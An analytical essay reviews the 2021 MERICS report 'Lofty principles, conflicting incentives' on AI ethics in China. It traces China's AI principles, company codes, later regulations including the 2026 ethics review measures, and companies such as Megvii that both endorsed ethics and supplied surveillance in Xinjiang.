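# "Lofty principles, conflicting incentives": the 2021 MERICS report on AI ethics and governance in China

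## The report and the principles it examined

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* is a study by Rebecca Arcesati of AI ethics and governance in China, which the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, published on 24 June 2021. Arcesati examined the ethical principles for AI that China's government, companies and scholars had written since 2017, and how far they had been put into practice. She found lively discussion and some progress in particular sectors, but also a wide gap between the principles and the standards, laws and company procedures needed to implement them (hereafter the "implementation gap").

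The PDF edition, Arcesati's *Lofty principles, conflicting interests* (2021), has "interests" in its title where the web version has "incentives". "Incentives" fits the argument better, because the text of both versions uses "conflicting incentives" to describe the position of firms that gain both from promising ethical AI and from supplying state surveillance.

Stiftung Mercator set up MERICS in 2013 because Germany had close ties with China but little research on the contemporary country, according to the foundation's *Explaining China*. In *Getting China right*, MERICS describes itself as Europe's largest research institute in this field. The foundation is still its sole shareholder and provided 52.6 percent of its funding in 2024, according to MERICS's *Governance* page. German ministries and the European Commission also paid for projects that year, though MERICS keeps editorial control.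 Arcesati studied at Peking University and now co-leads the institute's programme on science, technology and innovation from Brussels, according to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. She wrote the report for European policymakers two months after the European Commission proposed its AI regulation, and she ends the report with advice to them.

By then MERICS was under Chinese sanctions. On 22 March 2021 the EU sanctioned Chinese individuals and an entity over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where many Uighurs live. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded the same day by sanctioning ten people and four institutions, including MERICS, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021). The ministry accused them all of harming China's sovereignty and interests and of maliciously spreading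 "lies and disinformation", but gave no separate reason for sanctioning MERICS. It barred the ten people and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted business with those on the list. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations, and directors of other European institutes called the sanctions retaliation in SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021). China lifted its sanctions on sitting members of the European Parliament in spring 2025 but kept those on MERICS, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025).

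The quarrel probably came too late to influence most of the report's research. According to the endnotes, Arcesati consulted most of her sources between September 2020 and January 2021.

### Method and argument

Arcesati worked mainly from documents, including Chinese plans, white papers and draft standards, company codes, a stock exchange filing and press reports. For surveillance, she relied on investigations by Human Rights Watch and by IPVM, a research outlet that covers the video surveillance industry. For the chapter on scholars, she reviewed papers in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest repository of Chinese academic journals, but she does not say in her note on that review how many papers she read or how she chose them. These sources are good evidence of public promises but much weaker evidence of what happens inside a firm. Arcesati acknowledges that she could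 not tell whether company declarations were changing research and development or only improving reputations.

Arcesati argues that central and local governments, companies, academics and the public all shape AI ethics in China, so the field is not run entirely from the top, and regulation will come out of their interaction. A large gap remains between principles and practice. Other countries have this gap too, but Arcesati considers China's particularly pronounced because the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a core means of governing and ranks state control and political security above individual rights. Arcesati concludes that the EU has to deal with Chinese actors on AI, but should treat official talk of ethics with great caution and push back against surveillance uses and exports.

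The argument depends mainly on why the gap between China's AI principles and its practice is so large, since many governments publish principles and then fail to act on them. Time and better rules would close the gap if it came only from haste or weak administration. But if it comes from what the party-state (the Party and the government it directs) wants AI for, China could add many new rules without affecting the uses that matter most to the party-state.

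### The 2017 plan

The official starting point is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. It is mainly an industrial strategy. *Full Translation*, the English text by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), lists targets for three dates. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of AI laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies, and be able to assess and control the security of AI systems. By 2030 that system was to be more comprehensive, and China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

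The same plan sets numerical economic targets, with a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. The ethical targets have no measure, so officials could declare them met on almost any evidence. The legal section does contain concrete tasks: research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing and assigning responsibility, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and early safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots. Its heading refers to laws and norms "that promote the development of AI", which fairly reflects the plan's priorities. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council praised AI's ability to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and its role in maintaining social stability.

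The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 China's "Go-Go Era", a time of ambitious goals, large investment and minimal regulation. The principles that Arcesati examined date from those years. The Chinese Electronics Standards Institute made an early attempt in a 2018 white paper, which proposed three considerations: human interest, liability, and consistency of rights and responsibilities. The three texts that Arcesati treats as seminal then appeared within about three weeks of one another, in May and June 2019.

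### Three sets of principles

The Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, dated 17 June 2019, are the most official of the three. The Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee that March to draft them. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the full text and names all seven committee members. Five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including the chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The other two were company executives, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial recognition firm Megvii. Megvii had its own principles and, as Arcesati documents, did business with police in Xinjiang.

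| Principle | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI that serves the common well-being of humanity, safeguards "societal security", respects human rights and excludes malicious use |
| Fairness and justice | Equal opportunity; removal of bias from data, algorithms and products |
| Inclusivity and sharing | Greener industry, a smaller digital divide, no data or platform monopolies |
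| Respect for privacy | Limits on collecting and using personal information; a way to withdraw permission |
| Safety and controllability | More transparent and reliable systems that gradually become open to audit |
| Shared responsibility | Clear accountability for developers, users and beneficiaries; notice of risks |
| Open collaboration | Work across disciplines and borders, with respect for each country's own practices |
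| Agile governance | Rules that change with the technology; research into risks from more advanced AI |

Most of the principles resemble those of the EU and the OECD, although Arcesati warns that terms such as "human rights" do not carry their liberal meaning in the Chinese principles. The committee did not name a regulator, set a deadline or specify a penalty.

Three weeks earlier, on 25 May, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released the Beijing AI Principles. The academy is a research institute backed by the same ministry and the Beijing city government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also sat on the ministry's committee, led the drafting. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reported that leading universities and institutes endorsed the principles, as did an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba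 and Tencent.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has 15 principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Some are unusually specific for an AI ethics document. People affected by an AI system should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens, and developers should be cautious with applications that could have huge effects on employment. The last principle is to continue research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities in all areas.

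Danit Gal, a technology policy researcher writing for the British innovation foundation Nesta, considered this long-term, hands-on approach unique among the world's AI principles. Gal also highlighted the phrase "optimising symbiosis". Zeng derives it from the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which forms of life evolve together rather than compete, and applies it to people and machines.

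The third text was a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline, which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released for comment on 31 May 2019. The alliance had more than 250 regular members, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among its vice-chairs. But a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had led its founding, and New America's *Translation* (2019) of the draft pledge describes the alliance as apparently "pseudo-official".

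In Article 10 of the Joint Pledge, signatories promise to carry out ethical reviews and to build up supervision of their own industry. Gal found nothing like it in other principles, Chinese or foreign, and thought it would bring much stronger enforcement if the pledge materialised. But the text was a draft, it was unclear whether all members would sign, and its 18 articles contain no penalty for a firm that breaks the pledge. Still, in Article 9 signatories promise to test their algorithms continually to prevent discrimination by race, nationality or religious belief, among other grounds. A firm that signed the pledge and then sold software to pick out Uighur faces would be breaking a quite definite promise.

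The three texts differ in their language on individual rights, a difference Arcesati does not discuss. The Beijing AI Principles include respect for human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights", and the Joint Pledge opens with human freedom and dignity. The Governance Principles mention human rights and privacy but not freedom, dignity or autonomy. Zeng worked on both the academy's text and the ministry's, so a change of authors cannot fully explain the difference. Three short documents in translation are thin evidence, but they suggest that such language became less common as the texts became more official.

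### The company codes

Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, presented the company's AI principles at a government data conference in Guizhou on 26 May 2018, according to the timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI principles* (2019). This was twelve days before Google published its own principles and a year before the Beijing AI Principles. The investment manager Federated Hermes reports that safety and controllability rank highest among the four points in Baidu's code, and that the others include more equal access to technology and helping people to learn and grow.

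Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, issued its code the same year, calling for AI to be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Arcesati judged it the most detailed set of principles from any Chinese company at the time, with attention to specific problems such as algorithmic transparency.

Both companies put control of the technology near the centre of their principles. Baidu's other points mostly concern what AI should do for people, which is hard to check, whereas an engineer could at least try to test a given product for the other company's principles of reliability and comprehensibility. Arcesati gives neither company much credit for follow-through. She accepts that the codes represent good-faith intentions, but found that few firms had turned them into procedures and that firms were often reluctant to spend money and time on mechanisms for doing so.

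The heads of both companies also lobbied by submitting proposals on AI ethics in March 2019, during the annual session of China's legislature and its political advisory body. Li's proposal was one of the clearest cases of a company taking the initiative, and it asked the state to take charge. Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reported that he called for "government-led top-level design" and research on the subject.

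### What the scholars wrote, and left out

Academics held most of the seats on the ministry's committee, and Arcesati discusses several of them individually. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that innovation is outpacing ethics. He wants work on the risks of particular applications instead of abstract prescriptions, and he wants the public to have a role in oversight. Guo Rui of Renmin University has urged companies to set up ethics committees, and his 2020 book covers applications from recommendation algorithms to sex robots and "smart courts". Xue Lan, who chaired the committee, warned that tension between China and the United States was discouraging exchanges on AI governance.

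Zeng has gone furthest in drawing on Chinese philosophy, and proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value while serving on the UNESCO expert group that drafted a global recommendation on AI ethics. Some government representatives rejected the language of harmony, and the final text uses the phrase "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" instead. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022) treats this as a sign of growing Chinese influence on international standards, though it could equally show the limits of that influence.

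Arcesati did not think these prominent figures were typical. Most of the papers she reviewed were limited to concepts and proposals for regulatory frameworks, and critical research on specific applications was "mostly lacking", with some notable exceptions. In her chapter on healthcare, though, she reports that Chinese research on the legal and ethical problems of medical AI had "skyrocketed" since 2019. Both statements can be true if little of that research was critical, but without a sample nobody can check how rare critical work was.

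The sample came from Junhua Zhu of the University of Turku in Finland, who searched CNKI for "AI ethics" in journals from China's main social science citation index between 2011 and 2020. The search returned 328 articles, and Zhu removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 262. All but three of the 328 dated from 2019 or 2020, so the review mainly covers the two years before Arcesati's report. Zhu read each article line by line and recorded its authors and the ethical issues, real cases, proposed solutions and guidelines in it.

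Privacy came up most often, with 99 instances, followed by equality with 95 and threats to human agency with 88. This is evidence against the common idea that people in China do not care about privacy. Fewer than half of the articles (120) mentioned an actual case of AI going wrong, and the institutions in those cases were mostly foreign. Google appeared 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21. The Chinese institutions named most often were ByteDance (eight times), the social networking company Momo (seven) and Baidu (five). Discussion of systems launched by the government, such as facial recognition for surveillance, was "very limited".

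This supports and refines Arcesati's finding. Chinese scholars often criticised online shops that use algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same product, but they largely avoided naming Chinese firms and, above all, examining the state's own uses of AI. Zhu considers two explanations, that authors avoid controversy or that journals filter out criticism of domestic cases, and doesn't choose between them. The method relies on a single search term, so it misses papers that use AI "governance" instead of "ethics", and it covers only approved journals, so it also misses papers that editors rejected.

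Zhu's figures also show that scholars gave the official texts little weight at the time. Of the 110 articles that referred to any guideline, 21 cited the Governance Principles, compared with 40 mentions of the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and 37 of Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. As remedies, 69 articles proposed legislation and 52 proposed ethical principles, which Zhu takes as a clear preference for binding law. The margin is modest, but it shows that many Chinese academics shared Arcesati's doubts about relying on principles alone.

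### How much comes from the top

The report's key findings open with the claim that the field is not "driven entirely from the top", and part of the evidence for this is solid. Baidu and Tencent published codes before the ministry did. Cities also took different approaches. Arcesati describes Hangzhou concentrating on technical standards for self-driving vehicles and smart cities, while Chongqing planned preliminary ethical guidelines. Public anger also influenced regulation. When the face-swapping app ZAO set off a privacy outcry in 2019, regulators demanded corrections from its owner and soon afterwards issued rules on labelling synthetic media.

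However, a state body backed each of the three main texts, and the cities were acting in pilot zones under a mandate from the Ministry of Science and Technology. Arcesati acknowledges that the debate takes place under Beijing's supervision and "within the strict limits of the party-state's goals and interests", so the claim in her headline depends heavily on the word "entirely".

Haiqing Yu's more recent *China's Approach to AI* (2026) gives the state a more prominent role. It starts from an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage consists of energy, data centres, chips, talent and platforms, which the state plans together before inviting firms to compete on them. Provinces and cities also compete for talent and high-tech investment. Chinese chipmakers get a protected start through procurement mandates and tax breaks. Yu calls the outcome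 "managed pluralism", meaning real competition on terms the state has set.

Yu is writing about industrial policy, so applying the idea to ethics is an inference, but it fits rather well. The Ministry of Science and Technology picked the committee that wrote the Governance Principles and backed the academy behind the Beijing AI Principles, while a think tank under another ministry led the alliance behind the Joint Pledge. The drafters still had room to differ, and their wording on freedom and dignity shows that they did. Arcesati's claim therefore holds in a modest form. Many people wrote China's AI principles, mostly in state-backed groups, and in none of the three texts did they name the police, or any other state body, as a user of AI with duties of its own.

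## How far the principles became binding rules

Arcesati examined four ways of putting the principles into practice: city pilot zones, company self-regulation, public pressure and rules for particular sectors. By March 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology had announced 15 pilot zones and planned five more by 2023. Their main purpose was to stimulate local AI innovation, but the ministry also encouraged them to work on governance. The map in the PDF edition of Arcesati's report gives details for six. Shanghai had a governance working group and proposals for carrying out the principles, Tianjin wanted think tanks to build an AI governance platform, and Jinan planned a committee to advise on ethical risks. Chongqing came closest to lawmaking, with plans for preliminary guidelines, policies and regulations, but none of the six entries describes a duty backed by a penalty.

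Self-regulation also had official backing. In a 2020 white paper, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank behind the Joint Pledge, identified companies as the main bodies for governing AI in the near term. Companies had some reason to regulate themselves, since a scandal could cause trouble with regulators or the public, but few did more than write a code of ethics. Megvii set up an ethics committee, but it had no clear effect.

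### Public pressure

Ordinary users achieved more than either. Baidu's Robin Li drew intense criticism online in 2018 for suggesting that people in China cared less about privacy and were more willing to give it up for convenience. In a 2019 survey reported by the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy as facial recognition spread. Arcesati doesn't describe the sample, so the figure is weak evidence of national opinion, but it is consistent with what happened next.

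That year a customer sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won. Other lawsuits followed. Lawmakers tightened limits on biometric data in the new Civil Code, a standards body drafted a national standard for facial recognition data, and several cities restricted the technology or considered doing so. Arcesati thinks the timing was not accidental, and she may be right, but her evidence is mainly the order of events.

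The link is clearer for the face-swapping app ZAO, because the response was fast and specific. WeChat restricted access to the app, and the labelling rules came in November 2019, three months after the app's release. The rules covered audio and video made with deep learning (software that learns patterns from large sets of examples) and banned using the technology for fake news.

The wildlife park and ZAO's owner were both businesses, but Arcesati also mentions a backlash against officials in Hangzhou who were considering turning Covid monitoring apps into tools for long-term health assessment. She describes the backlash as particularly intense but reports no new rule resulting from it.

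### Healthcare and self-driving cars

Healthcare had more AI rules than other sectors, with about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria by 2021. Regulators mostly extended the risk assessments they already used for medical equipment, checking that each product was safe and kept its data secure. Data security was an obvious priority, since healthcare accounted for 60 percent of the 551 data breaches reported in China in 2017 and 2018.

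An equipment check of this kind can miss bias. Suppose a company trains a diagnostic system mostly on patients from big city hospitals. The system could have good average accuracy and well-protected data, and still make more mistakes with rural patients. An ethics committee might notice this, but most medical AI came from technology firms, and the existing committees had authority only over healthcare organisations. The committees in several provinces and cities also lacked AI expertise.

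Later rules closed part of this gap. In February 2023, the National Health Commission's *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023) set out ethics review for medical research on people. It named hospitals, universities and research institutes "and others", but not companies. That September, ten government departments issued general rules on ethics review in science and technology (hereafter the "2023 measures"). The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which contains these rules, explicitly makes companies responsible for reviewing their own work and requires them to have a committee if they do ethically sensitive research in medicine or AI. Expertise is still a problem. Liu Jurong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, told Zhang in *AI与伦理* (2026) that review committees varied widely in ability between institutions.

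Safety worries seem to have led China to scale back its industrial ambitions for self-driving cars. A few fatal accidents in China and abroad had caused wide public discussion, and in February 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's industrial planner, lowered its market-share targets for autonomous vehicles. Regulators aimed to have a basic system of standards by 2025. Regional rules for road tests dated from 2017, and national ones followed. Arcesati takes the lower targets as a sign that safety had gained importance. The technology may also have been harder to develop than planners expected, and she does not separate the two explanations.

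Industry did much of the work on standards. Baidu joined ten other large companies in a white paper on applying existing car safety standards to automated driving, and led work on China's first technical specification for information security in connected vehicles. Nearly everything Arcesati lists here concerns safety or data security, where manufacturers' commercial interests largely coincide with the public interest.

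### Data protection and the state

Data protection law was much weaker against the police, whose interests can differ more sharply from the public's. The national specification on personal information, updated in 2020, called for explicit consent before anyone collected biometric data. The draft Personal Information Protection Law imposed wide-ranging limits on companies and would also apply to government bodies, but Arcesati expected it to leave government surveillance powers largely intact because officials could always invoke national security or the public interest.

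In the main text of MERICS's web edition, Arcesati writes that the data regime leaves the government with "unrestrained power" to use citizens' data for policing. She is more careful in an endnote, where she acknowledges that the law would cover state bodies. The difference matters because critics can at least cite a law, even one with broad exceptions.

Arcesati's explanation is that Chinese officials frame the ethics of algorithms around collective interests, and the party-state claims to be the collective's only legitimate representative. On that view, the state protects the public by restraining companies but could endanger it by restraining the police. China has since enacted the law.

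### Three regulators

Within months of Arcesati's report, Chinese regulators were moving much faster. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, January 2022) compared three state bodies with different approaches to governing AI.

| Body | Approach | Output by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules for online algorithms, with a focus on public opinion | Thirty draft rules for recommendation algorithms; a three-year road map for all internet algorithms |
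| CAICT | Testing and certifying "trustworthy" AI | A white paper with JD.com; first certificates for facial recognition systems |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Ethics principles, and review committees inside organisations | Guidelines calling for committees; a set of ethical norms |

Sheehan thought the Cyberspace Administration's approach was the most mature and the most focused on how AI spreads information. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which had issued the Governance Principles, took the lightest approach, relying on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this was out of step with China's increasingly hands-on regulation of technology.

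As expected, the Cyberspace Administration was the first to produce binding rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms date from March 2022, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). Services must let users turn off personalised recommendations and must not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices, a practice Chinese scholars had often criticised. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They cover generated text, voices, music, images and virtual people, and include a similar duty to register.

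Rules on generative AI services, such as chatbots, came later in 2023. By then Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, had described Beijing as leading the way in AI regulation. The registers are in regular use. In March 2026 alone, the Cyberspace Administration published its sixteenth batch of registered synthetic media algorithms and a new list of registered generative AI services, according to Han Kun Law Offices' list of new regulations, *新法规目录* (2026).

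For consumer services, Arcesati's finding of a large implementation gap was out of date within about two years. But the first rules came from the regulator most concerned with information, and they served the party-state's interests as well as users'. Under the draft on recommendation algorithms, companies were to "vigorously disseminate positive energy" and also to explain and remedy harm to users. The algorithm rules apply to firms that send information to people over the internet. They cover news feeds and shopping apps but do not appear to cover a network of police cameras.

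### The 2026 Ethics Review Measures

Review committees took longer to become a legal requirement for AI. The 2023 measures took effect that December and covered all of science and technology. Ten bodies, this time led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adapted them to AI in the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (hereafter the "2026 Ethics Review Measures"). In Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, Wu Qi of the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, calls the new measures the country's first regulation specifically on AI ethics review.

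Sources give different dates because the ministry adopted the Measures before it announced them. The *China* entry in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 20 March 2026, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the announcement on 3 April. The Measures took effect on the day of issue, so they were apparently in force for two weeks before the public heard of them.

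China's new rules on AI ethics review require a second review by outside experts for three kinds of project. These are listed in an annex, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates along with the rest of the text. One is the development of systems that can influence public opinion, which would include a system that writes short news videos and decides which users see them. The others are systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that AI able to manipulate public opinion was already on the 2023 list.

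The company first needs an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. A company without a capable committee can hire an outside service centre. The project leader then submits a description of the algorithm, the data sources, the tests and the intended users, a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical requirements.

According to a patent attorney's Mondaq summary of the 2023 measures, the committee must have at least seven members, at least five must attend the review meeting, and decisions need the support of two-thirds of those present. Members consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, traceability and privacy. For the video system, they would ask how the company chose its training data, whether users can intervene in how the system works, and whether someone could use its logs to trace a harmful decision.

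The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, reject it or send it back for changes and another review. Complex cases can take longer. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee.

If the committee is satisfied, the company applies to the provincial authorities for expert re-examination. The experts check whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and is reasonable, and report within another 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on their report. After approval, the committee must normally check the project at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for projects outside the annex, and can suspend or stop it. If the risks change significantly, the company must repeat both the review and the expert re-examination.

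For most projects, the developer's own committee decides whether they go ahead, so Geopolitechs' comparison to the regulation of medicines is too generous. The Measures call for committees to work independently, and the 2023 measures require procedures for managing conflicts of interest, according to ETO AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*. But the company still pays for the committee and wants the product to go ahead.

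Review by outside experts would be a stronger check, but the video company could probably avoid it. Under Article 26, a project may skip expert re-examination if regulators already require registration or approval under the rules on algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and consider ethics as part of that process. The video system would have to register anyway. The law firm Zhong Lun reports that a working ethics committee has become a vital criterion when AI companies register algorithms, which suggests that registration would often meet the ethics condition. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The committee's own review remains compulsory, but for many commercial systems that shape opinion, the main outside check would come from the Cyberspace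 Administration, whose chief concern is information.

The Measures also set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. To punish a company for a careless review, an official would have to find a provision in one of those laws that applies. That should be fairly easy if the company has leaked personal data, but harder if its system is merely unfair.

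### Whether the Measures cover the police

The Measures do not mention the police. They cover research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity or public order, among other things, and they name companies among the organisations responsible for review, so they seem to cover a firm developing facial recognition for the police. The firm would need outside experts only if its product fitted one of the three categories in the annex. It is less clear whether the Measures cover how a police force uses a finished product, since the procedure mainly concerns development.

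Two other provisions leave room for different treatment. Ministries can make special rules for their own sectors, and these rules take precedence if they are consistent with the spirit of the Measures. Where the newer Measures do not cover an issue, the 2023 measures apply. They require organisations to handle matters of national security and state secrets according to law, but that provision does not explicitly exempt such work.

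Even a full review might not restrain surveillance much. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, describes one aim of the reviews as making sure that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". A committee that understood public order this way could treat a system's usefulness to the police as a reason to approve it.

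### Looking for enforcement

In May 2026 the industry ministry turned to pilot areas again. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the trial would begin in provinces with national pilot zones for AI in industry. According to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, each province nominated one or two cities for a trial from 1 June to 30 November. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects, a low minimum for six months. The ministry also wanted more than five standards and a database of ethics cases, and it offered successful regions publicity and preferential funding.

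In late August Xin Guobin, a vice-minister, said the ministry was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to Chengdu Shangbao's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). The Paper's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) reported in June that the social app Soul had set up an AI ethics committee. Neither account mentions a rejected project or a penalty. By contrast, Arcesati reported in 2021 that cities were already fining companies for breaking privacy rules.

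China still had no comprehensive AI law in October 2026, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a survey of local legislation in the Chinese news magazine Outlook Weekly. The State Council's 2017 plan had promised an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025. Ministries have arguably delivered that through separate rules, and provinces and cities are now drafting laws that combine requirements such as ethics review, algorithm registration and content labelling. Jiangsu's draft would require AI providers to explain, on request, algorithmic decisions that may affect people's rights in areas such as healthcare, finance, justice and public administration.

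Hangzhou's draft goes further towards regulating the state. It covers AI that assists public decisions, and provides for disclosing an algorithm's basic logic and main parameters and recording the whole decision process. The city's legislature had not yet given the draft a first reading. The magazine does not say whether "public decisions" would include those of the police.

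## Why companies that endorse AI ethics also supply surveillance

Arcesati attributes the weak limits on police use of AI to the priorities of China's leaders, who treat national security and stability as the highest collective goods, ahead of privacy, transparency, accountability and individual rights. They also regard stability as a condition for economic growth, and justify the Party's control of the legal system as necessary to ward off enemies at home and abroad.

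A government with these priorities sees no conflict between ethics principles and mass surveillance. It considers Uighurs in Xinjiang a terrorist threat, so it can count surveillance of them as protection for everyone else, while also trying to stop AI from harming the majority. If Arcesati is right, quoting the principles to Chinese officials will achieve little, because the officials don't think they are breaking them, even if outsiders see hypocrisy.

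### What the official terms mean

Under the first of the Governance Principles, AI must safeguard human rights and "societal security". Arcesati does not take "human rights" here in its liberal sense, and she reads "societal security" as keeping society stable by putting collective well-being, as the Party defines it, above individual freedoms. On that reading, a camera system that helps police break up a protest could satisfy the principle.

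Her reading of "harmony" is more speculative. She links the idea of harmony between people and machines to the 2017 plan's call for stronger "public opinion guidance", and suggests that the idea may show an intention to prepare society for more monitoring. But she has no evidence that the drafters, including Zeng Yi, who drew the idea from Chinese philosophy, had monitoring in mind.

The institutions' actions are better evidence. In 2018 the state think tank CAICT recommended using AI more vigorously in public security, which in Chinese official usage covers policing and the protection of social and political stability. It wanted to automate tasks such as censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. A year later, the industry alliance that CAICT led published the draft Joint Pledge, which included promises on human dignity and discrimination.

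The official meaning of "AI safety" has since become much more explicit. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), examines a new national standard for generative AI and its accompanying test questions. The standard lists 31 categories of risk, including obscenity, discrimination, breaches of privacy and violations of "core socialist values". The test set classifies a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration as a violation of those values. Models must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the forbidden categories.

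### Regulator, sponsor and customer

The values of China's leaders explain why the state wants surveillance. Private firms supply it, Arcesati argues, because the government regulates AI companies, supports them through its policies and is often a major client. This leaves firms little power to push back and gives them political, financial and reputational reasons to build what the police need, the "conflicting incentives" of her title.

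The financial reasons are the easiest to document. According to IPVM figures that Arcesati cites, the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua won contracts worth more than $1 billion from police in Xinjiang between 2016 and 2018. She says less about the reputational reasons, but a firm that serves the police well presumably gains standing with other officials who award contracts.

Her claim that firms can't refuse has less support. She names no company that turned down police work and suffered for it. The claim is a reasonable inference from China's political system, where even the most successful entrepreneurs have no secure protection against the state. But it is hard to test, because many firms don't seem to want to refuse. When IPVM asked the camera maker Uniview about its software for tracking Uighurs, the company replied that it pursued "tech for social good" through an ethics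 code and an ethics panel.

Uniview was one of several such companies. Arcesati reports that investigators had linked Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk to software for tracking minorities, and that Alibaba had developed facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs. The speech recognition company iFlytek helped police monitor communications in minority languages.

Within China, the incentives may conflict less than the report's title suggests. The state rewards companies for writing ethics codes and for supplying the police, so a company can please the same officials by doing both. The conflict costs companies money when foreign governments, investors or customers object, as happened to Megvii.

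### Megvii

Yin Qi, who sat on the committee behind the Governance Principles, founded Megvii in Beijing with two classmates from Tsinghua University. By 2019 Megvii had become the world's biggest provider of third-party authentication software through its facial recognition software, Face++, according to Dai in the *South China Morning Post*. People in China used Face++ to unlock phones, make payments and prove their identity at banks and airports.

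The table follows Arcesati's timeline of the company, with the date of a correction by Human Rights Watch added.

| Date | Work on AI ethics | Police work, investigations and sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | Megvii becomes a technical support unit of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang |
| April 2019 | | *The New York Times* reports that Megvii helped to develop software for recognising ethnic minorities |
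| May 2019 | | Human Rights Watch reports finding Face++ in a Xinjiang police app |
| June 2019 | | Human Rights Watch corrects its report |
| July 2019 | Megvii publishes six principles, a staff code of conduct and a protocol for customers, and sets up an ethics committee | Megvii argues that it cannot prevent others from misusing its technology |
| October 2019 | | The US Department of Commerce puts Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology |
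| January 2020 | Megvii opens an AI governance research institute | |
| July 2020 | Its chief executive speaks on privacy and ethical use at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | |
| December 2020 to January 2021 | | IPVM publishes new evidence that Megvii developed technology to detect Uighur faces |

The police app belongs to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the main systems for mass surveillance in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the authorities there were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps, while Arcesati writes "at least one million". She notes that people, not machines, still decided whom to label a terrorist. But early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow it without question, according to Ryan and colleagues. The human decision may therefore often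 have been a formality.

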